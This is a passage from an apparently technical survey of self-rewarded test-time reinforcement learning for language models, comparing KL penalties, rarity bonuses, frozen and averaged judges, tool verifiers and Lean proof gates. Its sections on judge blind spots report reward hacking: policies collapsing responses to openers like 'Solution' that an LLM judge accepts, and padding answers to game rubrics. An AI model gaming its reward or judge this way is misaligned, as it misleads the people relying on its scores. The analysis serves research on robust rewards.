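The division makes the penalty noticeably weaker at large values of β. At small values, GRPO's form of the penalty preserves slightly more variety, but not enough to matter. Even at β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library, only about one rollout in 1,700 would give a different answer from the rest.

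*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined how many successful groups of attempts a small model needs before it learns a task with verified rewards. The number was about the same with both a penalty (β = 1) and GRPO's division as with neither. This also fits the idea that the division offsets much of the penalty, though the experiment did not involve self-reward.

One remedy is to drop the division and correct the weights in the penalty, which Vojnovic and Yun show restores the plain objective. The operator would still have to choose a β far above the usual range.

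### Three regimes, and a bonus for rare answers

Instead of pulling the policy back towards the original model, an algorithm can directly reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong such a force must be. They use "exploration" for any term that keeps the policy spread over many answers. Their theory follows the probabilities of the answers to one question as the strength of exploration changes, and finds three regimes:

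- **Weak exploration:** only collapsed policies are stable, so the model ends up committed to one answer.
- **Intermediate exploration:** both collapsed and varied policies can be stable, and the starting policy decides the outcome.
- **Strong exploration:** only varied policies are stable, so even a collapsed model spreads out again.

In this example, a TTRL vote has ten possible answers and groups of 16. One answer leads, the rest are equally likely, and a force pulls the policy towards an even spread over all ten. If neither the reward nor this force is divided by the standard deviation, the boundaries lie at coefficients of 0.363 and 0.766. If GRPO divides only the reward, they rise to 0.806 and 1.587.

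In the middle regime, a smaller penalty coefficient is enough to prevent drift if the penalty is applied early. With a simpler reward, equal to the probability that another rollout agrees, and ten possible answers, the coefficient needed is 0.14 when the leading answer has 15% of the probability and 0.27 when it has 40%.

The original TTRL code for the Qwen2.5-Math models uses a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Hwang and Hwang note that this is more than 300 times smaller than any of their lower boundaries for the majority reward. The comparison is rough, because a KL penalty pulls towards the original model rather than an even spread, and the code applies it token by token, but the gap is large enough that these differences probably don't matter.

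The exploration term they tested most fully is a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G rollouts in a group give the same answer, each of those rollouts receives an extra reward of c × ln(G/N). The necessary size of c follows from a group that is one vote short of unanimous:

- Each of the G − 1 agreeing rollouts receives 1 + c × ln(G/(G − 1)).
- The single dissenter receives c × ln(G).
- The dissenter scores higher if c × ln(G − 1) is greater than 1.

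The threshold is therefore 1/ln(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of eight, 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.24 for groups of 64. Near collapse, each update makes the leading answer more common below this threshold and the rare answer more common above it.

This holds if the algorithm adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already magnified the vote's advantage, so for groups of 16 the threshold rises to 1.53 near collapse and to about 0.94 to 1.07 when the model's answers are still varied.

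Hwang and Hwang tested these thresholds at test time by adapting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 128 MATH-500 problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They used the known answers to choose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its samples gave the same answer. After 200 steps of plain TTRL, 66% to 79% of the assessable problems had collapsed. When they added a bonus of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% collapsed in all six runs. When they added the same bonus after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed.

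Preventing collapse did not make the model more accurate on a single attempt. The table gives average scores before and after adaptation. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single response, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct response among 32.

| Measure | Before | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Pass@32 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 71.0% |
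| Majority vote over 32 | 53.7% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a scoring model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus saved many correct answers that TTRL would have eliminated, but it removed almost all of TTRL's gain in pass@1. It would be more useful in a system that can choose well among responses than in one that shows users a single response. But even when a separate model chose the best response, the original model did better than either adapted version. The problems were unusually unfavorable to TTRL, so the losses may be smaller on a more typical set.

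Larger bonuses caused new problems. With a bonus of 0.8, one of three runs stopped giving answers in the required format, and nearly all its responses reached the length limit. In the other two runs, pass@1 averaged 24.3%, well below its level before training.

A bonus that depends only on how common an answer is also cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their one-question model, exploration that treats all answers alike does not change how the answers rank. Changing which answer wins requires information that distinguishes the answers.

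In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) try to get that information from the model's confidence. Their method, DARE, gives every answer a base reward that rises with its frequency and with the model's confidence in it. It then adds a bonus for rare answers in which the model is confident, and discards answers with very little support. In one illustration, a correct answer appears four times and a wrong one seven times. A vote would give the correct answer no reward, but DARE gives it a base reward of 0.24 plus the bonus.

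At test time, DARE beat TTRL on all five benchmarks with both models that Du and colleagues tried. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DARE scored 19.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for TTRL, and its average gain over the five benchmarks was 2.6 points. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bonus, because DARE also changes the base reward. The bonus would also go to a rare answer that is confidently wrong.

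### Larger coefficients and other divergences

Raising the penalty weight β far enough would limit collapse, but it would limit useful learning by the same amount. With β at 2, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises only to 52% under the plain objective, whether it is right or wrong. The penalty also preserves the original model's ranking of the other answers, including its mistakes.

Most tests of larger penalty coefficients come from ordinary training with verified rewards, where a higher reward means a better answer. These tests measure how much a penalty reduces learning more directly than how well it limits drift under a self-reward.

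*PrAg-PO* (2026) raised the penalty weight β to 0.04 in a long run on maths problems. Collapse came later, but accuracy was substantially lower. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared 0.04 with 0.001 and found smaller differences. The larger value lowered image classification from 56.3% to 53.9% and question answering from 65.8% to 63.6%, though one of the four scores rose slightly. It also did not make training smoother, and for about 200 steps the model wrote very long, often nonsensical responses.

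Even very small penalties can measurably reduce accuracy. In *AGPO* (2026), raising the penalty weight β from zero to 0.001 lowered pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 30.1% to 28.5%, while pass@256 barely changed. Training for hundreds of steps without a penalty led to a noticeable decline, but setting β to zero still gave the best results in practice.

Gradually reducing the penalty during training may give more of its benefit with less of its drawback. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of the model's output fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and progress soon levelled off. With β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving for longer. Removing the penalty later is reasonable when the reward is verified, but with a self-reward it would also remove the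 limit on how far the model can drift.

One test of a larger penalty coefficient (β) did use a reward without known answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and rewarded them for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. It recommends setting β to zero when the reward includes known answers and starting at 0.05 when it doesn't.

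The self-reward cannot be used to choose β, because the consistency score rises steadily as β falls. The paper therefore recommends choosing β by judged accuracy on a small held-out set. It also recommends raising β if answers become more alike in wording but less accurate, if responses get shorter, or if the KL divergence grows quickly.

Some researchers argue that the problem is the form of the penalty as well as its size. *ARMOR* (2026) tested penalties up to a β of 1 in continued training, starting at the stage where further optimisation was doing harm. At standard strengths, the model could collapse onto a few shortcuts and incur only a small penalty, provided the original model sometimes used them too, because the divergence is weighted by the new policy's probabilities. At the extreme setting, the penalty discouraged all change, good or bad, and pulled the model back towards its weaker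 starting state.

Weighting by the reference model's probabilities instead heavily penalizes dropped answers, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) sketches a proof that neither weighting prevents a model from collapsing onto a few problem-solving strategies, because large enough rewards outweigh the reference-weighted penalty too. The table for GRPO shows an example, in which the penalty has this form and still permits near-unanimity at ordinary values of β.

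*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. This would help when several outcomes deserve a reward. But majority voting rewards only the most common answer, so a policy with probabilities proportional to those rewards would still end up with a single answer.

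### Scores without an upper limit

A reward based on voting is at most 1, which limits what the policy gains from any one response. Some self-rewards are scores with no fixed maximum, and for these a KL penalty can fail in another way if the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are rare but much more common than their size would suggest.

Suppose the original model has a 1/x² chance of producing a response whose score is too high by x or more. The chance of an error of a million or more is then one in a trillion. If the policy produces such responses once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats, but the average score rises by at least 100 with no improvement in the answers. The policy can raise the average score without limit by producing errors that are even rarer under the original model, while the divergence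 stays close to zero, so no fixed β prevents this.

If the chance of an error fell exponentially with its size, as e^(−x), a large enough β would stop the same strategy from gaining without limit. Each time the policy chose an error of size x, it would add about x nats to the divergence from the original model, and the resulting penalty would outweigh the reward. Capping the score removes the unlimited gain in either case. But at ordinary values of β, even a reward of 1 easily outweighs the penalty for collapse, a problem that majority voting already has.

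## Does a frozen or separate judge stop the drift?

A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving but leaves the self-reward unchanged. Another option is to change the judge, meaning whatever assigns the reward. In plain TTRL, the judge is the current policy, so every update also changes later labels. The table lists the alternatives from least to most independent of the policy.

| Judge | Effect on the feedback loop | Errors that remain |
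|---|---|---|
| Current policy's vote | None | Wrong majorities grow; any shortcut that makes answers agree earns the full reward |
| Slowly averaged copy | Delays the effect of an update on later labels | The starting model's mistakes; drift that lasts long enough to reach the copy |
| Frozen initial copy | Stops updates from changing the judge | The starting model's mistakes, now permanent |
| Different model | Also separates the judge's mistakes from the policy's, in part | Mistakes that both models make; the judge's blind spots |
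| Panel of models | Outvotes the mistakes of a single judge | Mistakes that most of the panel makes |

How the judge works also matters. Some judges answer the question themselves, and the policy earns a reward by matching their answer. Others read the policy's response and grade it. The policy's wording can mislead a judge that grades the response, but it has no effect on an answer that a separate model produced.

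### A slowly averaged copy

An averaged copy follows the policy at a distance. After each update, the algorithm recalculates every weight in the copy:

new copy = m × old copy + (1 − m) × policy.

With m at 0.99, the copy takes 69 updates to absorb half of a lasting change in the policy's weights and about 300 to absorb 95% of it. Brief swings in the weights therefore hardly affect the labels, but steady drift still reaches them about 100 updates later.

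Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, add the copy's votes to the policy's own. Each question goes through four steps:

1. Both models answer. By default, 24 of the 32 responses come from the policy and eight from the copy.
2. A filter removes responses with unusually low entropy, to keep some variety. The cut-off is Q1 − 0.75 × (Q3 − Q1), where a quarter of the responses have entropy below Q1 and a quarter above Q3.
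3. The most common remaining answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO updates the policy on its own responses only, and the copy then moves slightly towards the new policy.

Bai and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base ordinary training on the MATH training problems, without the answers. They compared M-GRPO with the voting method of Shafayat and colleagues, which used 64 rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent.

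| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 34.4 |
| Plain voting, best version | 79.2 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 38.3 |
| Plain voting, final version | 47.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 28.5 |
| M-GRPO without the filter, final version | 79.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 37.9 |
| M-GRPO with the filter, final version | 79.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 39.7 |

(The paper labels the fourth row as plain voting, but its coding score matches the gain that the text gives for M-GRPO.)

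M-GRPO's final version did about as well as the best version of plain voting, which Bai and colleagues had to pick using the true answers. So the averaged copy mainly kept performance from falling. The filter added at most about two points, a small gain on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

The policy still holds three quarters of the votes, though, so the copy can't change the result once 17 of the policy's 24 responses agree. M-GRPO can therefore correct a label while the policy's responses are split, but not once that many give the same wrong answer.

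In the teacher variant of *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an averaged copy of the policy votes on the labels instead of the policy itself. This teacher samples eight responses, and their majority answer becomes the label for eight responses from the policy. The averaging weight rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher follows the policy quickly at first and then almost stops changing. The teacher is also GRPO's reference model, which saves memory but means the KL penalty no longer has a fixed reference.

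The tests used ordinary training with several Qwen and Llama models. Runs lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 competition problems. Plain voting collapsed on both datasets, while the teacher variant stayed stable. A second variant, which took labels from the current policy's answers to a reworded version of each question, remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. This suggests that removing the current policy from the labelling matters more than having it answer a reworded question.

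An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, measures the effect of the averaging. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on DAPO-14k.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 78.6 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| Frozen starting model | 78.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 17.9 |
| Averaged copy | 80.6 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 19.7 |
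| True answers | 86.6 | 61.8 | 49.4 | 25.9 |

The averaged copy did best of the three label sources that need no reference answers, because its labels improved along with the policy. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the frozen model's labels stayed about 25% correct, while the accuracy of plain voting's labels rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. The comparison overstates plain voting's performance, at least for that model, because its reported score of 73.4% on MATH-500 was measured before the collapse, which reduced it to 2.8%.

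These runs are too short to show that an averaged copy prevents drift indefinitely. Under the published schedule, the starting model still contributes over a fifth of the teacher's weights after 300 steps. Shafayat and colleagues' model did not peak until 400 to 600 steps, so these runs could easily have ended before a slower failure appeared.

At test time, the averaged teacher did not improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues adapted two models to the 83 AMC problems and sampled 64 responses to each problem. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.6% with the teacher and 44.4% with plain voting, while Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.3% with the teacher and 51.4% with voting. The teacher did preserve more variety in the responses. With it, Qwen2.5-7B found a correct answer at least once on two more problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base on five more. Over a short adaptation, it seems that the teacher's delay reduces learning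 somewhat and there is no collapse for it to prevent.

### Labels fixed in advance

A frozen copy of the starting model can label every question once, before training begins. Shafayat and colleagues tried this in ordinary training by storing the majority answers of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and then training the model on them. Accuracy was comparable to live voting, and training was much more stable.

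Stored labels remove the reward for a constant answer. If the label is 1 on 2% of problems, a policy that always answers 1 earns an average reward of 0.02, compared with 1 under live voting.

An extreme test by He and colleagues, in which 1,024 updates on fixed labels reduced accuracy to zero, seems to contradict this. But their 1.7B model learned from one problem per update, while Shafayat and colleagues normally used 16. Fixed labels don't reward a constant answer, so the tiny batches and outdated responses are a more likely cause of the collapse. Either way, freezing the labels doesn't prevent collapse when the optimiser is unstable.

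The larger drawback is that the starting model's mistakes become permanent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial vote on AMC was right on about half the problems, and a policy that learned to match it perfectly would score no higher, well below what TTRL reached. Relabelling from a later checkpoint would raise this limit if the checkpoint were better, but it would also add any drift that had already occurred to the labels.

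### Frozen judges for open-ended answers

When the policy's responses are free text, a frozen model usually has to read them. SERPO, Wang and colleagues' rubric method, was tested at test time against two voting methods that use a frozen copy of the starting model to read the responses.

In the simpler version, the reader condenses each of 16 responses into a recommendation of at most 15 words. A program groups recommendations that share enough words, and responses whose recommendations fall in the largest group earn a reward. In the stronger version, the reader splits each response into separate claims. A claim is accepted if at least half the responses support it, and each response's reward is the share of accepted claims that it covers.

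The reader is frozen in both, but the votes still come from the policy's latest responses, so an omission those responses share can win the vote. SERPO's frozen copy instead grades responses against its changing list of criteria. The table gives scores after 30 passes.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | Qwen3.5-9B, HealthBench | Qwen3.5-9B, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
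| None (starting model) | 32.3 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 68.6 |
| Vote on the recommendation | 34.3 | 57.9 | 53.8 | 67.4 |
| Agreement on claims | 43.7 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 83.2 |
| Larger judge with official rubrics | 56.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 | 90.2 |

SERPO beat the stronger voting method by 3.7 to 8.2 points with half as many responses per question. In ablations on HealthBench with Qwen3-4B, it scored higher with a frozen judge and changing criteria. Training the judge along with the policy lowered the score from 49.8 to 43.2. Keeping the first set of criteria lowered it to 43.5, and responses grew to 2.3 times their original length, compared with 1.4 times under full SERPO. Once a response meets all the criteria on a fixed list, the list offers little further guidance, and padding may be the easiest way to gain any remaining reward.

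### When the policy learns the judge's blind spots

A frozen grader can't drift, but the policy can move towards responses that the grader scores inaccurately. Researchers first studied this problem with reward models, which are networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. If a policy is trained enough against a fixed reward model, the model's scores keep rising after the real quality of the responses has begun to fall, which is called overoptimisation.

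*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for language-model judges with a simple sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

The judge's bias may favour long answers, flattery, or a response's claim that it has met every criterion. Training raises the judge's total score, and overoptimisation begins when bias accounts for the increase while true quality stays flat or falls. A phrase that the judge favours may earn a reward on every question, like the constant answer under voting.

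*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an extreme example from ordinary training, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged a policy's responses by comparing them with reference solutions. The responses shrank to openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them, and the judge consistently accepted them. This happened even though the judge was a large model and had access to the reference solutions.

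A blind spot in a judge does no harm until the policy samples responses that fall in it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies for 300 steps with a fixed judge as the only reward and, every ten steps, counted the wrong responses that the judge accepted. Twelve runs showed clear exploitation. One check used a judge built to accept every answer written outside the usual answer box. The policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In a run where the policy had not been seeded with the habit of answering outside the box, it produced only five such responses in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw.

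Limiting the number of updates also limits how far training can exploit flaws in a frozen grader, so the grader is somewhat safer for short adaptations than for a service that runs for months on varied questions. A frozen grader needs fresh checks on the policy's latest responses, because its accuracy on the original model's responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. A small check can mislead even when the policy isn't trained. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 examples matched human labels on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

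### A different model, or several

Using a different model as the judge helps only if it rejects the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one common mistake 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct responses. Training favours the right answer if the judge accepts the common mistake 20% of the time, but favours the mistake if the judge also makes it and accepts it 95% of the time. The judge could have the same overall accuracy in both cases.

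The larger judge in the SERPO table was Qwen3.6-27B, from the same family as the policies it graded, so they probably share some mistakes. The experiment can't show how much a separate judge helps, because this one also had the benchmarks' official rubrics. Training with this judge raised scores more than SERPO did on the benchmark used for adaptation, but SERPO scored higher on the held-out benchmarks in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Some of these gaps are within the variation between evaluation runs, but the pattern is what one would expect if the policy had partly learned the official rubrics rather than the subject.

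Adding judges reduces errors only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of nine 2.0%. Now suppose half of each judge's mistakes are on responses that mislead the whole panel, and the rest are independent. A majority of three is then wrong 13.1% of the time and a majority of nine 10.1%, and adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Training can make this worse because responses that the whole panel wrongly approves are reliably rewarded, so the policy produces more of them.

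### Should the judge learn too?

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoVerRL* that a judge should improve with the policy. They use one model that alternates between solving problems and checking solutions. For each question, the model takes a vote over 32 solutions, then checks up to eight that reached the majority answer. The question stays in training only if more than half of those checks are positive.

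The checker also learns from the vote. It is trained to label solutions with the majority answer "correct" and solutions with the least common answer "incorrect", with equal numbers of each. When a check finds an error, the model is also trained to revise the solution.

In ordinary training on MATH, CoVerRL beat plain TTRL with all three models that Pan and colleagues tried, by 2.7 to 3.8 points in average first-attempt accuracy over four benchmarks. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% under CoVerRL but stayed near 70% under TTRL. CoVerRL also clipped its updates less tightly than the baseline, which may account for part of the gain.

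Freezing the checker removed nearly all of its benefit over TTRL. Average first-attempt accuracy was 36.9% with a learning checker, 33.4% with a frozen one and 33.1% under TTRL. The starting model was a poor checker, and freezing it kept it from improving. The learning checker rejected about 22% of wrong solutions at first and nearly 50% by the end, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of correct ones.

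If the vote is right on 70% of questions, a checker that catches 22% of wrong answers by itself raises the accuracy of the remaining labels to about 74%, and one that catches 50% raises it to about 82%. The rest of the rise to 88% probably came from better votes.

Since the checker's labels come from the vote, it learns to accept popular mistakes and may learn to reject correct answers that are rare. It can also collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method for training a checker, without balancing the examples labeled correct and incorrect, the checker ended up rejecting almost everything. Final accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from about 45% to nearly zero. In another test, they removed the extended reasoning from the checks, and the checks shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps.

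SERPO and CoVerRL reached opposite results on training the judge, probably because their judges had different jobs. SERPO's frozen judge decides whether a response meets one narrow criterion, which the starting model may already do well. CoVerRL's judge has to find errors in a whole mathematical solution, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base started with only 55.8% checking accuracy on MATH-500. Freezing the judge is better when it is already competent. A weak judge needs to improve, but if it is trained only on the policy's vote, the feedback loop remains. Known answers, or a judge that can run code, would provide a training signal from outside the loop.

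### What a second model costs

Storing labels uses the fewest computing resources because the starting model answers each question once, and the system can then unload it. This works for a fixed batch, but with a stream of new questions the judge has to stay available.

At two bytes per weight, a frozen 8-billion-parameter copy takes about 16 GB of memory, and a 72-billion-parameter judge takes about 144 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold. If the updates change only a small set of added weights, the system can recover the starting model by switching those weights off, which takes almost no extra memory. The teacher in Co-rewarding needs no additional model when GRPO already keeps a reference model, but it raises the number of responses per question from eight to 16.

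Grading free text takes more computing. SERPO grades eight new responses per question on up to 15 criteria, so it may need 120 verdicts per question on new responses alone. Wang and colleagues ran it on eight H100 processors, two of them for the frozen judge. Thirty passes over HealthBench's 500 questions took about 80 processor-hours for Qwen3-4B and 144 for Qwen3.5-9B. That is roughly 10 and 17 processor-minutes per question, far more than it takes to write an answer. A live service would probably have to answer first, then judge and update afterwards.

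## How much do verified rewards help, and how should they be mixed in?

In ordinary training, developers prepare the checks that produce verified rewards in advance. A question that arrives at test time comes without an answer, but a system can often check part of its response or practise on other problems with known answers.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program gives the expected output on the available tests | Bugs that the tests don't cover |
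| Recomputing arithmetic | The calculation is right | A misread question |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | The formal statement has a valid proof | A formal statement that differs from the question |
| Constraints in the request, such as a word limit or file format | The response has the requested form | Poor content |
| Stored tasks with known answers | The model can solve those tasks | Mistakes on the live question |

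For some requests, almost nothing about the response can be checked. Yang and colleagues give creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as examples, because several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality can depend on context or later consequences. If someone asks how to break bad news to a friend, a program can count the words in the reply but can't tell whether the advice is good. The only remaining options are a model-based judge or stored tasks from other subjects.

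Where some answers can be checked, there are three ways to mix verified rewards with the self-reward from voting. Averaging combines both rewards on the same question. Gating uses the verifier's result when it disagrees with the vote. Interleaving still uses the vote to reward live questions, but adds questions with known answers to the updates.

### Averaging on one question

Let λ be the weight on the verified reward, so that each rollout receives

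λ × verified reward + (1 − λ) × vote reward.

If the majority answer is wrong, it receives a reward of 1 − λ and the correct answer receives λ. The correct answer gains on the wrong one only if λ is greater than one half. Under the plain objective, a positive λ below one half still slows the drift. Raising λ from 0 to 0.4, for example, shrinks the wrong answer's lead in reward from 1 to 0.2.

GRPO can remove even that benefit because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the group contains only these two answers and the correct one has share q, that standard deviation is |1 − 2λ| × √(q(1 − q)). Dividing by it cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards and leaves only its sign.

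In the earlier divisibility question, five rollouts answer 52 and three give the correct answer, 46. If a perfect verifier has 40% of the weight (λ = 0.4), the rewards are 0.6 for 52 and 0.4 for 46. The advantages are +0.77 and −1.29, the same as with no verifier, so the verifier has no effect. At λ = 0.5 the rewards are equal and the update is zero. Any larger λ gives the same update as the verifier alone.

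This result is weaker when the votes include other wrong answers. With four votes for 52, two for the correct answer, 46, and two for something else, a λ of 0.4 raises the advantage of 46 from −1 to zero. But 52 still has an advantage of +0.82, so it continues to become more likely relative to 46.

The verifier's weight, λ, matters only when the vote and the verifier conflict, because both rewards favour the same rollouts when the vote is right. In a conflict, a reliable verifier should outweigh the vote. An imperfect verifier needs more weight than a perfect one. If it passes correct answers with probability a and the wrong majority with probability b, the correct answer receives a higher average reward than the wrong majority only when λ exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + a − b). For a verifier that passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the threshold is 59%.

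### Letting tools weight the vote

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses the check one step earlier, when the system chooses the pseudo-label. Its method, T3RL, works as follows:

1. The policy samples 64 rollouts.
2. A second language model reads the question and each rollout, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer.
3. An interpreter runs the program. The rollout passes if its answer matches the output.
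4. In the best-performing setting, each passing rollout counts as five votes and every other rollout as one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

GRPO then trains on 32 of the rollouts with the usual rewards of 1 and 0. The main verifier was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model. The table gives test-time accuracy in percent, first for TTRL and then for T3RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
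|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but T3RL came out ahead in all 15 comparisons. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.2 points on each of the two easiest levels, 2.3 on each of the next two and 2.0 on the hardest. The gain in points is therefore roughly flat from the third level up. The paper describes the gain as growing with difficulty, which is true when it is measured as a percentage of TTRL's score, because that score falls as the problems get harder.

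Running code accounts for only part of the improvement. On AIME, the 1.5B verifier raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3% without running code, and to 20.8% when it ran code. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote its own checks, it reached only 16.7%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B did almost as well with their own checks as with the external verifier's.

The verifier judged 73.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rollouts correctly. It passed only about half of the correct rollouts, and the reported error rates imply that it also passed a little over a fifth of the wrong ones. A rollout that passes gets five votes and any other gets one, so a correct rollout is worth about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.9. The correct answer can therefore win with roughly 60% as many rollouts as its main rival, if the verifier's mistakes don't favour that rival. Counting only the passing rollouts was less reliable,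 probably because a few false passes could then decide the label.

A weak enough verifier lowers accuracy. A 0.5B verifier often copied the rollout's answer into a print statement, so its check confirmed whatever the policy had written. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy, accuracy on MATH-500 was 32.0% with the verifier, compared with 34.6% under TTRL.

The largest gain was on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, which the Z3 solver tested. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL reduced it to 48.6%. The solver checks the logic exactly, but the result still depends on a correct translation.

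### A proof as the gate

In T3RL, the vote can override the check. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the check reject the answer that wins the vote. The policy's rollouts vote on an answer, and a separate system tries to state and prove in Lean that the winning answer is correct. If the proof succeeds, rollouts with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

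When the proof fails, Chen and colleagues penalise the majority answer and favour the more popular of the remaining answers. Rewarding the majority would restore the feedback loop, and giving every rollout zero would stop learning on that question. The penalty grows with the majority's share. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 52, two answer 46 and one answers 47, and Lean can't verify 52. With the penalty setting at 1, each rollout gets about −0.23 for answering 52, +0.49 for 46 or +0.18 for 47, and the eight rewards sum to zero.

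In this case the fallback helps the correct answer. But a proof can also fail because the system translated the question badly or ran out of time, and then the same rule penalises a correct majority. Skipping the question would be more cautious at test time, since it gives up some learning but adds no new error.

In ordinary training on maths problems with three models, JURY-RL beat the other label-free methods on maths benchmarks. Its single-attempt accuracy matched that of training on the true answers, and it produced more varied solutions. These results support proof-gated rewards for mathematics, but most live requests have no formal statement to prove.

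### When the model does the checking

In an experiment, He and colleagues tested a weaker kind of check. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 3, 7 and 25, a player can make 46 as 25 + 3 × 7. Evaluating an expression is easy even when finding one that reaches the target is hard.

He et al. used ordinary training on 4,000 such puzzles for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. After writing an expression, the model answered a second prompt asking whether it was correct, and that verdict became the reward. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dipped as the policy began to exploit its own verdicts. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, while true performance kept rising. By the end, both models performed much better than versions trained on an entropy-based reward.

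This was still self-reward because the model did the checking itself. A short program can evaluate every expression exactly, and He and colleagues used one to measure accuracy and train a comparison model. The result shows that self-reward can work better when checking is much easier than solving. Learning also depended on the model's ability to follow the checking prompt. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two wordings of that prompt, while its instruction-tuned counterpart learned with both and rose from above 60% accuracy to over 80%.

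### Practising on stored problems

A system can also practise on checkable problems that resemble the questions it faces at test time. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) calls this a test-time curriculum, or TTC-RL. The researchers assembled about 265,000 tasks with known answers or unit tests. For each set of target questions, their method uses the model's internal representations to choose about 1,000 relevant and varied tasks. It then trains the model on those tasks, but not on the target questions, using GRPO without a KL penalty.

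The table compares TTC-RL with majority-vote TTRL at test time. Scores are percentages. Each TTC-RL score is the highest in its run after smoothing, so it doesn't show whether performance later fell.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 21.7 | 23.3 | 69.6 | 49.1 |
| TTRL | 42.5 | 30.0 | 85.4 | 51.1 |
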